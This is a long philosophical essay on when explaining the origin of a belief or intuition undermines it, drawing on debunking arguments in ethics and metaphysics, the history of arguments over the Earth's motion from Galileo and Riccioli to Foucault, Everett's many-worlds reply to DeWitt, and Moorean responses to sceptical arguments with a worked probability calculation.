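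An explanation can also be right about what caused a belief without showing that anything is wrong with the belief. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between *analytic* truths, which are true by meaning alone, and other truths. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he was troubled because he suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. White doubts that the causal story does much damage by itself in cases like this. Much of the worry comes from the disagreement, since able philosophers at Harvard know the same arguments and reject their conclusion. That would be a reason for doubt even if nobody knew what had caused either opinion.

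White's view seems right for many everyday uses of "you just believe that because". Someone may believe that the Earth is round only because they went to school, but school is a good source of information about this. The sunlight virus is different because it would produce the same belief whether or not sunlight was dangerous. However, learning the cause of a belief can be a reason to give it up even when nobody disagrees with it. If everyone on Earth had the virus, nobody would dispute that sunlight was dangerous, but discovering the virus would still be a reason to stop believing it.

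### Does the truth of a claim have to explain the intuition?

Gilbert Harman proposed a more general test in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton" has evidence for protons because a proton is part of the best explanation of that thought. Someone who sees children set fire to a cat immediately thinks that they are doing something wrong. According to Harman, this person's upbringing and moral principles can explain the thought without assuming that the act really is wrong. The moral judgment is therefore evidence about the person's psychology, but not about right and wrong.

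Alvin Goldman applied similar reasoning to metaphysics. The belief that an object survives gradual change may come from mental rules of "good continuation", like those that make people see a dotted line as one line. The puzzle about how many grains make a heap may arise because people prefer sharp categories but also put things that barely differ in the same category. If such explanations are complete without any facts about survival or heaps, Goldman sees no reason to treat the intuitions as a way of detecting those facts.

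Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Institutions*, reconstructs the argument as follows.

1. Apart from beliefs about what judgments they make, people are justified in believing only claims that are part of the best explanation of why they make the judgments they do.
2. Moral claims are not part of that explanation.
3. So people are not justified in believing any moral claims.

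Nicholas Sturgeon accepted the test but argued that moral claims can pass it. If the children had been doing nothing wrong, perhaps because they were stroking the cat, the observer would not have thought they were doing something wrong. The wrongness therefore seems to affect the judgment. Pust objects that Sturgeon has changed the action. The observer judged that setting fire to the cat was wrong, so the relevant question is what they would have thought if that same act were not wrong. But if it is wrong at all, it presumably had to be, and it is unclear what would follow from something impossible. The same difficulty affects arithmetic, because nobody can say what people would believe if 2 + 2 were not 4.

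Pust's main objection is that the test does not meet its own standard. The first premise is a claim about when beliefs are justified. It is hard to argue that the truth of this claim helps to explain why anybody judges anything, and anyone who found such a role for it could probably find one for moral claims too. So if the premise is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Pust adds that apparently only intuitions about which beliefs are justified could support the premise, and the premise excludes that kind of support.

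A sceptic could reply that they don't need to believe the premise themselves. If people who trust intuitions accept it, their trust undermines itself. Pust answers that the premise isn't intuitive enough, since many of the beliefs that seem best justified would fail the test. He also reports that Goldman denies holding the premise. Goldman has suggested only that if a complete explanation of an intuition leaves out the fact in question, there is a *presumption* that the intuition is inaccurate. Pust thinks the objection still applies, because Goldman treats the presumption as decisive for metaphysical intuitions.

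In *Philosophical Intuitions and the Need for an Explanation*, Harper defends the test by separating intuitions about the world from intuitions about our own concepts. A person's concept of knowledge helps explain why they judge that someone in a story does or doesn't know something, so these judgments pass the test as evidence about the person's concept. Harper argues that intuitions about the concept of justification pass in the same way, and that these intuitions support the test. The intuition that the world ultimately consists of tiny indivisible objects fails because no known process connects those objects to anyone's thoughts about them.

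This saves the test from refuting itself, but it has a serious drawback. Harper concedes that if a defender of metaphysical intuition has a different concept of justification, the two may simply be using the word differently. The defender wanted to know whether such intuitions are a good guide to the world, and a fact about Harper's concept doesn't answer that. Harper adds that scientists have had great success with inference to the best explanation. That success is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that every justified belief must come from it.

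Harper makes a stronger point against Pust's later suggestion that the reliability of intuitions about necessary truths needs no special explanation. He imagines Norman, a clairvoyant who loves the number 423 and gives it as the answer whenever a sum comes to about 400. When Norman says that 137 + 286 = 423, he is right, and that answer could not have been wrong, because it is a necessary truth. But his method is no better than guessing. This suggests that even for necessary truths, it is fair to ask whether the process behind an intuition would give the right answers to other questions of the same kind.

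Asking whether there is some reason to expect an intuition to match the truth is a better test than asking whether the truth helped cause the intuition. Tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing today's belief that the sun will rise, but the belief is justified because the Earth's rotation accounts both for the sunrises people have seen and for the next one. When someone has explained an intuition fully and found no reason to expect such a match, the intuition is much weaker evidence.

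### What do people take to discredit a belief?

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo tested how people without training in these debates respond to explanations of beliefs. In most of their experiments, participants read about a man called Michael who believed, for example, that there is a God, that germs cause some diseases or that killing an innocent person is wrong. Michael then learned something about the origin of his belief, and participants rated how this should affect his confidence, from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident).

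| Experiment | What Michael learned about the belief | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (173 people) | It goes with brain activity typical of true beliefs | 1.36 |
| | It goes with brain activity typical of beliefs on that topic | 0.83 |
| | It goes with brain activity typical of false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 (107 people) | The brain region involved is working normally | 0.75 |
| | The brain region involved is working abnormally | −0.06 |
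| 3 (258 people) | It is more common in people with a normal brain, gene, way of thinking or childhood attachment | 0.34 |
| | It is more common in people in whom one of these is abnormal | −0.17 |
| 4 (196 people) | A brain system is doing what it evolved to do | 0.39 |
| | A brain system is defective | −0.45 |

The figures of −0.06 and −0.17 are too close to zero to show that participants thought Michael should lose confidence. Participants didn't think that a scientific explanation discredits a belief just by being scientific. In the first experiment, even learning that a belief goes with the usual brain activity for its topic made them think Michael should be more confident. They made an exception for moral beliefs, which they didn't think he should doubt even when his brain activity was typical of false ones.

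The fourth experiment, which was about belief in God, also varied whether the brain activity was common or rare, but this made no difference. Participants' judgments depended on whether the brain was working properly, and Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people treat proper functioning as a sign of truth. Participants did so in the second experiment even though the story stated that activity in the brain region had no connection with whether a belief was true.

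This is a poor rule for deciding what to believe. People whose eyes and brains work normally see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal and get the Monty Hall problem wrong. A system can do what it evolved to do and still mislead us on questions it didn't evolve to answer. So learning that an intuition is a normal product of the human mind doesn't tell us whether to trust it.

The fifth experiment asked 539 people about an imaginary discovery linking either belief in God or atheism to normal or abnormal brain activity. They answered seven questions, including whether schools should teach the finding in science classes and whether other researchers should repeat it first. Atheists were more sceptical when the finding linked atheism to abnormal rather than normal activity, and when it linked belief in God to normal rather than abnormal activity. The differences among believers were in the same direction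 but were not statistically significant. People pleased to explain away their opponents' intuitions may therefore want to ask whether they would accept equally weak evidence about their own.

### When the appearance is the thing itself

Explaining away normally relies on a gap between how things seem and how they are. A stick can look bent but be straight. Many philosophers deny that there is such a gap for pain. John Searle argued that for consciousness, the appearance *is* the reality. If someone feels exactly as though they are in pain, they are in pain, and no explanation of what caused the feeling could show otherwise.

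This is the standard objection to *illusionism*, the view that experiences don't really have the private, felt qualities they seem to have, such as the awfulness of a toothache. Illusionism would contradict itself if the appearance of pain were itself a felt quality. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish replies that critics misunderstand what an illusionist means by "seem". He means that people's awareness of their own minds *represents* their experiences as having such qualities. A representation can be inaccurate, and it doesn't need to have the feature it represents, just as a painting of a fire isn't hot. Frankish doesn't deny that people with toothache are in a state that makes them wince and call the dentist.

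The reply shows that illusionism is coherent, but it limits what an illusionist can say about seemings. Many philosophers who think that seemings justify beliefs describe them as conscious experiences with a distinctive feel. An illusionist can't accept that description literally and has to treat a seeming as something more like a representation or an inclination to judge. Critics will say that this leaves out what needs explaining, namely that toothache hurts.

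David Chalmers, who believes that consciousness is real and hard to explain in physical terms, gave the debate a new focus in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018). The meta-problem is to explain why people *think* that consciousness is so hard to explain. Science should in principle be able to explain why they say so by describing processes in their brains, perhaps without mentioning consciousness. If so, an illusionist can argue that people would have the same convictions whether or not they were conscious, and that it would be a coincidence if those convictions were true.

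Chalmers considers this one of the best arguments for illusionism, but he doesn't accept it. He thinks it is more certain that people feel pain than that every premise is correct. He adds that consciousness may be closely tied to the brain processes that produce the convictions, in which case their truth would not be a coincidence. Illusionists have proposed several solutions to the meta-problem, but none has won general agreement. By Ichikawa's standards, they have not yet explained the intuition away, because they have not established the psychological claim their explanation depends on.

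Even if Searle is right, his point protects only claims about how experiences feel. We certainly feel at rest, even though the Earth is moving. Similarly, we may be unable to be wrong about whether something hurts, but we could still be wrong about whether the pain is *objectively* bad, because that claim is about more than the feeling.

### Reasoning against the rules of reasoning

Suppose a psychologist explains why people accept *modus ponens*, the rule that lets them infer q from "p" and "if p, then q". Perhaps people who reasoned this way had more children. A debunker might then argue: "If people would find the rule obvious whether or not it was valid, they shouldn't trust it. They would find it obvious either way. So they shouldn't trust it." But this argument uses *modus ponens*, so anyone who accepts its conclusion can no longer rely on the step that led to it.

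Silva reports that Laurence BonJour and George Bealer make similar claims about intuition in general. BonJour holds that to accept a conclusion because of an argument, a person needs a reason to think the premises support it, and that only intuition can provide that reason. Bealer argues that people need intuitions even to decide what counts as an observation, an explanation or a valid argument. Some philosophers reject BonJour's requirement and say reasoning competently is enough. On their view, a person could use *modus ponens* without relying on any intuition about it.

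Defenders of intuition must dispute the evidence that it is unreliable. As Silva argues, pointing out that an argument against intuition defeats itself is not enough to restore trust in it.

It is much harder to show that a basic rule of logic is unreliable than to show that a single class of intuitions is, because every test of the rule involves some reasoning. People can still question a rule by looking for cases where it goes wrong. Russell found such a case for naive comprehension, and in 1985 Vann McGee tried to find one for *modus ponens*, using the 1980 American presidential election. Ronald Reagan was the leading Republican, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was well behind him, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. Before the vote, people had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson.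 By *modus ponens*, if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. Yet that seems false, since Carter was far more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan lost.

Most philosophers blame something other than *modus ponens*, such as a shift in what "if" means. But McGee's challenge is intelligible, and it doesn't depend on what causes people to accept the rule. Moral intuitions are less protected from debunking than logic is, because someone can study where they come from, and argue about whether that origin makes them trustworthy, without assuming that any of them is true.

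## Why did the appearance that the Earth stands still give way?

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked his student Elizabeth Anscombe why people say it was natural to think that the Sun goes round the Earth. She supposed it was because it looks that way. He asked how the sky would have looked if the Earth had seemed to turn instead. Futility Closet's *Revolution* reprints this exchange. In her 1959 book, Anscombe adds that she answered by leaning back, sweeping her upturned hands through an arc and putting on a dizzy expression, and Wittgenstein said, "Exactly!" On a turning Earth the sunrise would look just as it does now, but she had been assuming that people would feel giddy.

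Wittgenstein's question doesn't show that people were wrong about how things seemed to them. To someone watching a sunrise, the Sun does seem to move and the ground does seem still. Passengers in a stationary train sometimes have the opposite impression, that their own carriage is moving, when the train beside them pulls out. In both cases, observers can see only that two things are changing position relative to each other, but one of them seems to be moving. The Sun would cross the sky in the same way whether it circled the Earth or the Earth turned, so its apparent movement doesn't favor either explanation.

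Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer whose Earth-centred system lasted 1,400 years, accepted that the look of the sky didn't rule out a turning Earth. He rejected the idea because he thought a turning Earth would leave clouds and birds behind. So the case for a resting Earth relied mainly on nobody feeling any motion or seeing its effects.

For people living before 1600, the Earth's apparent stillness was good evidence that it did not move. When they travelled fast, on horses or in carts, they felt jolts and wind in their faces. If the Earth turned once a day, the ground in Italy would have to move at nearly 1,200 kilometres an hour, and they reasonably but mistakenly expected to notice it.

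### The stone dropped from the tower

The best-known argument against a moving Earth concerns a stone dropped from a tower. A stone takes about 4.5 seconds to fall from a 100-metre tower. If the Earth turns, a tower on the equator travels east at about 465 metres per second, so it moves about 2.1 kilometres during the fall. Opponents of Copernicus reasoned that the tower would leave the stone behind, so the stone would land far to the west. It lands at the foot of the tower, so they concluded that the Earth is at rest.

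The argument assumes that a stone loses its sideways motion when someone lets go of it. Galileo attacked this assumption in a passage of his *Dialogue* (1632), which Graney (2011) quotes in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*. Galileo asks the reader to go below decks on a large ship with some butterflies, a bowl of fish and a bottle dripping into a narrow-necked vessel. While the ship is at anchor, the butterflies fly equally easily in all directions and the drops fall into the vessel. The same happens when the ship moves at a steady speed, because the butterflies, the drops and the air all share its motion. In the same way, a stone at the top of a tower shares the tower's eastward motion and keeps that motion as it falls.

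The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this reply famous in *Against Method*. He thought that Galileo had replaced a *natural interpretation*, his term for an idea so closely attached to a perception that people do not notice it. Someone at the foot of the tower sees the stone stay close to the wall as it falls. They think they saw it move straight down through space, but that is a further claim. Gray's lecture slides, *Galileo Theory Choice and Theory Change*, compare this interpretation with Galileo's.

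| | Old interpretation | Galileo's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Which motion people can notice | All motion | Only motion relative to themselves |
| What the falling stone proves | The Earth is at rest | The stone does not move sideways relative to the Earth |
| What a moving Earth predicts | The stone falls at a slant | The stone does not move sideways relative to the Earth |

Feyerabend concluded from such cases that revolutionary scientists proceed "counter-inductively", according to *Relativism, a Case Study*. In his view, they put forward hypotheses that conflict with accepted facts, then turn those facts into support by inventing new ways of experiencing them. If scientists could do this whenever they liked, they could protect any theory from any observation.

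Galileo could not reinterpret appearances whenever he liked, though, because people could check his interpretation on a ship, without any astronomy. In 1640 the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi had stones dropped from the mast of a moving galley, and they landed at the foot of the mast. This showed that the old interpretation was wrong about ships, so its defenders needed a reason to think it still held for the Earth. That is a much better argument than merely suggesting that an appearance might be misleading, but it didn't make the falling stone evidence that the Earth moves. As Gray puts it, Galileo "defuses" the objections without proving them wrong. In an earlier work, Galileo had used much the same thought experiments against Copernicus.

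### What should people notice on a turning Earth?

A character in the *Dialogue* goes too far in concluding from the ship that every experiment offered against the Earth's rotation is worthless. The ship moves in a straight line at a steady speed, whereas a point on the Earth's surface moves in a circle. Circular motion has effects that people can measure, even if everything around them shares it.

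One effect is on weight. Keeping a person moving in a circle takes some of the pull of gravity, so a scale shows slightly less than it would on a still Earth. The Earth turns at a rate ω of about 0.0000729 radians per second, and its radius R at the equator is about 6,378,000 metres. The acceleration needed to keep someone there moving in a circle is

ω²R ≈ 0.034 metres per second per second

At the equator, the Earth's spin reduces the effective acceleration of gravity by about 0.034 metres per second squared out of 9.8, or about 0.35 per cent. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, this is like losing 240 grams. Nobody could feel it, especially since it is constant. The Earth would have to turn about 17 times faster to throw people off the equator. The yearly motion round the Sun is even harder to feel, because the Sun's gravity accelerates people and the ground beneath them almost equally.

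The Earth's rotation should also make the falling stone land slightly to the *east*, which is not what opponents of Copernicus expected. The top of a tower is further from the Earth's centre than the foot, so it moves east slightly faster, and the stone keeps this extra speed as it falls. At the equator, the distance can be calculated in three steps.

1. As seen from the turning ground, a body falling at speed v picks up eastward speed at a rate of 2ωv. This is the Coriolis effect, named after a nineteenth-century French physicist.
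2. After falling for a time t, the stone has speed gt, so it is picking up eastward speed at a rate of 2ωgt. Added up over the fall, this gives an eastward speed of ωgt².
3. Adding up the eastward speed over the fall gives an eastward distance of ωgt³/3.

For a fall of 100 metres, t is about 4.5 seconds and the distance is about 2.2 centimetres. Graney (2010), in *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth*, also gives a simpler calculation, which multiplies the extra speed of the tower's top by the time of the fall. The result, 3.3 centimetres, is too high because it ignores that the direction of gravity changes as the stone moves east, which pulls the stone back a little. In Bologna the correct figure is about 1.6 centimetres, and at the poles it is zero.

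Opponents of Copernicus expected the stone to land about two kilometres west of the tower if the Earth turned, when they should have expected it to land two centimetres east. On a still Earth, it would land directly below the point of release. Someone who watches where the stone lands can rule out two kilometres west, but cannot tell two centimetres east from directly below.

### Riccioli's 126 arguments

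The case of Giovanni Battista Riccioli, an Italian Jesuit astronomer, is a good test of whether people resisted Copernicus because they could not give up the appearance that the Earth stands still. In 1651 he published the *Almagestum Novum*, a book of more than 1,500 pages that lists 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against. Later writers often mocked the list, and one, in a nineteenth-century encyclopaedia, accused Riccioli of judging by the number of arguments instead of their weight.

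Graney found that Riccioli did not do this. Riccioli thought there were good replies to all 49 arguments on the Copernican side, but also to most of the 77 on his own. Only two of the 77 were religious, and he rejected both. One was that if the Earth were not at the centre of the universe, Hell might not be at the lowest place.

Riccioli also accepted that shared motion answers the objections about birds, clouds and wind. He rejected argument 30, that we would feel the Earth's motion within ourselves, as mathematically mistaken. Argument 24, that it is absurd to replace motions everyone can see with motions nobody can, does rely on appearances. Riccioli lists no reply to it, but his main case rested on other arguments.

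He was also a careful experimenter. He needed a pendulum that swung once a second to time falling bodies, so he and nine other Jesuits counted a pendulum's swings for 24 hours. They counted 87,998 instead of 86,400, so he adjusted the length and tried again. He and his team dropped objects in Bologna and found that they accelerated at about 9.6 metres per second per second, within 2 per cent of the modern value. They used this figure against Galileo, who had suggested that a falling stone really moves in a circle at constant speed. On that theory, a stone would take six hours to fall to the centre of the Earth, which is far too slow. This result refuted Galileo's explanation of falling, but it did not refute the motion of the Earth.

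Riccioli preferred to Copernicus's system one like that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Tycho's system predicts the same positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, as seen from the Earth, as Copernicus's does. Galileo had shown with his telescope that Venus circles the Sun, which refuted Ptolemy's system but was consistent with Tycho's. To decide between Copernicus's system and Tycho's, astronomers had to look at the stars or at effects of motion on the Earth itself.

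#### Missing parallax and giant stars

If the Earth goes round the Sun, astronomers should see a nearby star in a slightly different direction after six months, a shift called *parallax*. Nobody had detected any, and Copernicus explained that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. He was right, but this was an addition to the theory, and it had an awkward consequence.

Through a seventeenth-century telescope, a star looks like a small round disc. Astronomers naturally took the disc to be the body of the star. The further away a star is, the larger it must be to look that size. Let θ be the apparent width of the disc and p the parallax, which is the angle that the radius of the Earth's orbit would span as seen from the star. Then

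width of the star / radius of the Earth's orbit = θ/p

Suppose that a star's disc looks 10 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and that astronomers would have noticed a parallax of 10 arcseconds. Since they noticed none, the parallax must be smaller than that, and the star must be wider than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is more than 100 times the Sun's width. Better instruments made the problem worse, because astronomers could have detected a smaller parallax and still found none, so the stars had to be even further away and larger.

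Riccioli measured the discs of 21 stars and explained how others could repeat the measurements. He calculated that on Copernicus's theory some stars would be as large as the Earth's orbit, whereas on Tycho's theory the stars could be just beyond Saturn and of ordinary size. The Dutch Copernican Philips Lansbergen accepted the giant stars in 1629 and said they displayed the greatness of God. Riccioli did not call this reply impossible, but he thought it would not satisfy a prudent person.

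The discs were an illusion. Light spreads out when it passes through a telescope's opening, which makes even a point of light look like a disc. So Riccioli's most powerful argument also relied on an appearance. Nobody could explain that appearance away in 1651, and astronomers did not fully understand it until the nineteenth century.

#### Missing effects of rotation

Riccioli saw that shared motion does not hide every effect of a turning Earth. He correctly argued that a cannonball fired north should drift east, because it starts from ground that moves east faster than the ground further north. He also thought gunners would already have noticed the drift, since he believed the best of them could put a ball down the muzzle of an enemy's cannon.

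This part of his case was weaker. In Bologna, a ball that flew 300 metres north in one second would drift by only about 1.5 centimetres. Galileo had considered a similar effect on shots fired east and west, and estimated it at about an inch at 500 yards, a range at which cannon were accurate only to about a yard. Gunners would have noticed nothing unusual whether or not the Earth turned, so the lack of reports from them was almost no evidence either way.

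A falling weight looked more promising. In 1679 Isaac Newton wrote to the scientist Robert Hooke, explaining why the weight should land to the east and suggesting that a fall of 20 or 30 yards might be enough to settle the matter. Hooke tried the experiment and failed. By the formula above, a 30-yard fall in London would give a deflection of about 2 millimetres, which a draught or an uneven release could easily hide.

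Graney concludes that Tycho's system fitted the available evidence better in 1651. That seems right about the stars, but it overrates the argument from cannonballs. Some historians doubt that the evidence decided the matter for Riccioli. Edward Grant, who admired Riccioli's even-handedness, thought that "biblical and theological arguments proved decisive" for him. As a Jesuit, Riccioli could hardly have endorsed Copernicus in print. But whatever his motives were, the argument from star sizes was a good one.

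### How astronomers found the missing effects

The first direct evidence of the Earth's yearly motion came from a search for parallax. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley tracked a star called Gamma Draconis and found that it shifted by about 20 arcseconds to either side of its average position over the year. The shifts came three months out of step with those that parallax would produce, so they had to have another cause, which Bradley worked out in 1728. Just as rain falling straight down seems to slant towards a person walking through it, starlight seems to come from slightly ahead of the moving Earth, an effect astronomers call *aberration*. The Earth travels at about 30 kilometres per second and light at about 300,000, a ratio of 1 to 10,000, which corresponds to the angle of about 20 arcseconds that Bradley observed.

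On Copernicus's theory, one motion of the Earth accounts for all these movements, which follow the same yearly pattern in stars all over the sky, whatever their distance. A follower of Tycho could still have said that the stars themselves move this way, but then every star would have to move in step with the Sun.

The effects that Riccioli had asked for took longer to find, as Graney relates. Most of them turned out to be very small.

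| Objection in 1651 | Size of the effect | What answered the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Falling bodies do not land to the east | 1.6 cm in a 100-metre fall at Bologna | Ferdinand Reich found a definite deflection in a German mine shaft in 1831 |
| The stars show no parallax | About 0.3 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni | Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838 |
| Distant stars would have to be gigantic | Spurious discs, made by the telescope | Astronomers came to understand the discs in the nineteenth century |
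| Shots to the east and west do not go high and low | About an inch at 500 yards | Loránd Eötvös detected the underlying effect on weight in the early twentieth century |

In 1851 the French physicist Léon Foucault gave the best-known demonstration that the Earth turns. He hung a heavy pendulum from the dome of the Panthéon in Paris and set it swinging. Over an hour, the line of its swing turned by about 11 degrees relative to the floor. At the North Pole, a pendulum would keep swinging in the same direction relative to the stars while the ground made a full turn beneath it each day. In Paris the line of swing turns more slowly relative to the floor, and at the equator it doesn't turn at all.

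Pendulums had come up in the debate two centuries earlier. The French scholar Marin Mersenne had suggested that if the Earth moved, a long pendulum might swing 20 or 30 fewer times an hour in the evening than in the morning. Riccioli tried this with a shorter pendulum, at various times of day and night, and found no difference. He was counting the swings, but the effect Foucault later found was a change in their direction.

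### When did it become reasonable to believe that the Earth moves?

By 1851 hardly any scientist needed convincing that the Earth moves. Gray quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that important astronomers who were not Copernicans are difficult to find in the middle of the seventeenth century and impossible to find by its end. Gray infers that the argument was effectively over by 1633. Riccioli is an obvious exception, and Graney thinks Tycho's system remained a serious option until Newton's ideas were well established.

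Even if most astronomers were Copernicans by 1633, they may not have had good enough reasons. Galileo's main evidence *for* the Earth's motion was the tides. He believed that the Earth's daily and yearly motions combined to make the sea slosh. A papal commission pointed out in 1632 that his theory suggested one high tide a day, whereas there are usually two. Riccioli added that the effect would probably be too small to explain the tides, and that sailors knew the tides followed the phases of the Moon. The tides therefore gave people no good reason to become Copernicans.

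After 1632, anyone who had followed Galileo's argument about the ship had an undercutting defeater for the appearance of rest. They knew they would feel no motion whether or not the Earth moved, so they should have stopped treating the feeling as evidence that the Earth was still. Riccioli had stopped by 1651. But the defeater was no reason to believe that the Earth moved, and a reasonable person who knew about the star discs could still have preferred Tycho's system or suspended judgment.

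Newton's *Principia*, published in 1687, gave astronomers reasons to believe that the Earth moves. Newton explained falling stones, the Moon and the planets by a single force of gravity, which acts between all bodies and is stronger when they are more massive. On this theory, the Earth cannot hold the Sun in orbit. The two bodies circle a common centre of mass, which is deep inside the Sun because the Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth. Tycho's system predicted the same planetary positions, but it had no comparable explanation of why the Sun and planets move as they do. The historian Owen Gingerich, whom Graney cites, argues that Newton's explanation is what persuaded astronomers. He remarks that nobody celebrated Bessel's parallax or Foucault's pendulum, because Newton had already settled the question.

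Gingerich's account is convincing. It suggests that belief in the Earth's motion became reasonable some time between 1687 and 1728, as people tested Newton's theory and Bradley added direct evidence. The parallax problem remained, but these strong independent reasons to think that the Earth moved made it reasonable to infer that the stars were very distant and that something was wrong with the discs, even before anyone knew what.

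### "Do you feel the motion of the earth?"

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett used the Earth's motion to defend a much stranger theory. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of states, such as being here and being there, but someone who measures its position always finds it in one place. The usual account is that measurement makes one of the possibilities actual. Everett left this step out, so in his theory every result occurs, each in its own "branch" of the world with its own version of the observer. People now call this the many-worlds interpretation.

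The physicist Bryce DeWitt objected that real observers do not branch. He wrote that he could testify to this by introspection: "I simply do not branch." In *Everett's Letter to Bryce DeWitt of May 31, 1957*, Everett said he couldn't resist asking, "Do you feel the motion of the earth?"

Everett argued that a theory can give a very unfamiliar picture of the world without conflicting with anyone's experience. To check for a conflict, people have to work out what the theory predicts they will experience. Copernicus's critics skipped this step when they argued that the Earth cannot move because nobody feels it moving. Newtonian physics implies both that the Earth moves and that its inhabitants won't feel it. Everett claimed that his own theory likewise implies that no observer would ever be aware of branching, because each branch develops as if the others were not there.

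If Everett is right, DeWitt's introspection is not evidence for or against the theory. DeWitt was aware of only one result of each measurement, but on Everett's theory every version of DeWitt would be able to say the same. DeWitt was making Anscombe's mistake of supposing that he would notice something if the theory were true. He later became one of the theory's leading supporters.

The test is demanding when people apply it properly. The theory itself must imply that nobody would notice; its defenders can't simply add that claim. The theory must also predict people's other observations, including how often each result occurs in a long series of measurements. Critics have challenged Everett's theory on this last point, because it is hard to say what it means for one result to be more probable than another if both are certain to occur.

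Everett was also unfair to Copernicus's opponents. He described their objection as something "any fool can plainly see", but Riccioli had considered and rejected the argument that we would feel the Earth move. On the same day, Everett wrote to Philipp Frank, a philosopher of science who had written about how hard it was for Copernicus's theory to win acceptance. According to the archive's description of *Hugh Everett letter to Philip Frank, 31-May-1957*, Everett compared the rejection of his theory by the physicist Niels Bohr and his followers to the treatment of Copernicus by the religious and scientific authorities. The comparison is not evidence for Everett's theory, since the authorities have also rejected many false theories.

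Everett did not claim that passing his test proves a theory. He wrote to DeWitt that "any number of theories can be constructed which will adequately portray our experience", and that choosing between them must be "largely a matter of taste". He preferred his own because he thought it was the simplest adequate one. He also denied that any theory should count as "true" or "real", but a person can use his test without accepting that view.

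The history of astronomy supports the concession but not the remark about taste. In 1651 the theories of Copernicus and Tycho both predicted that people would feel at rest, so feeling at rest could not decide between them. Astronomers then found things that one theory explained better than the other, such as the yearly shifts of the stars. In his letter, Everett cites no such observation and says only that his theory agrees with experience at least as far as ordinary quantum mechanics does. His question to DeWitt removes an objection to the theory, but believing in the other branches requires a further reason.

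## Can an argument overturn what seems certain?

Astronomers stopped believing that the Earth is motionless because of measurements, but philosophers have argued for conclusions at least as surprising without measuring anything. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nothing moves, and sceptics have argued that nobody knows whether they have hands. One sceptical argument uses the example of a brain in a vat that a scientist supplies with the experiences of an ordinary life.

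1. A person's only evidence about the world around them is how things appear to them.
2. That evidence is neutral between their having hands and their being a handless brain in a vat, since things would appear the same either way.
3. Someone whose evidence is neutral between two possibilities doesn't know which is actual.
4. So nobody knows that they have hands.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and each premise has some appeal. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered arguments of this kind by comparing certainties. He thought one of Bertrand Russell's sceptical arguments rested on four assumptions, and replied that he was more certain of knowing he was looking at a pencil than of any one of them, "let alone all four". McPherson (2009) points out in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* that Moore didn't try to say which assumption was wrong.

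Philosophers now call this a *Moorean argument*. Someone who argues this way rejects an argument's surprising conclusion because the denial of that conclusion is more certain than the argument's premises. David Lewis defined a *Moorean fact* as something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. This is a bold claim, because "any" covers arguments that nobody has thought of yet.

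### When nobody can find the mistake

Moore's reply can be reasonable, even though people normally reject an argument by finding a fault in it. If someone can't find a fault, either the argument has none or they have missed it. The more certain they are that the conclusion is false, the more reasonable it is to suspect that they have missed one.

Guillon (2023), in *The Dynamic Strategy of Common Sense Against Radical Revisionism*, discusses one of Zeno's arguments. To run from Athens to Babylon, Atalanta must first cover half the distance, before that a quarter, before that an eighth, and so on without end. She must therefore cover infinitely many distances. Infinitely many distances add up to an infinite distance, which nobody can cover in a finite time. So she can't make the journey, and by the same reasoning nothing can move.

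The claim about adding distances is mistaken, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Mathematicians had no precise general theory of such sums until the nineteenth century. An Athenian who couldn't answer Zeno was still right to believe that people walked across the marketplace.

Logic alone doesn't settle which belief to give up. As Guillon says, Zeno's listeners already believed in movement when they accepted his premises, so he had found a conflict among their beliefs. They could resolve it by arguing, just as validly, that things move and so at least one of the premises is false.

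### How far should confidence fall?

Suppose someone is 0.99 confident of a claim, P, and then meets a valid argument against it. The argument has three premises, and the person is 0.95 confident of each. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the person's confidence in the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857. The probability that at least one is false is about 0.143.

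If the person hasn't yet noticed that the premises conflict with P, they may treat P as independent of them too. There are then three possibilities:

- P and all the premises are true: 0.99 × 0.857 ≈ 0.849
- P is true and at least one premise is false: 0.99 × 0.143 ≈ 0.141
- P is false: 0.01

When the person sees that the argument is valid, they can rule out the first possibility. The other two add up to 0.151, so their confidence in P should be 0.141/0.151, or about 0.93. If they had started at 0.90, the last two figures would have been 0.128 and 0.10, and their confidence would have fallen to 0.128/0.228, or about 0.56. In both cases the argument multiplies the odds on P by 0.143, which lowers them from 99:1 to about 14:1 in the first case and from 9:1 to about 1.3:1 in the second.

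The calculation also shows how a flaw can be hard to find. For the person who started at 0.99, the probability that all three premises are true drops to about 0.06, but the probability of each premise on its own is still about 0.67. They should be almost sure that at least one premise is false, even though they should also think each one is probably true.

The person who started at 0.90 was less certain of P than of any single premise, but should still think P more likely than not, because the probability that all the premises were true was only 0.857.

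This assumes the premises are independent. If they all came from one theory, so that they were either all true or all false, their joint probability would be 0.95 instead of 0.857, and the argument would be much stronger.

| Starting confidence in P | Confidence afterwards, if the premises are independent | Confidence afterwards, if they are true or false together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
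| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

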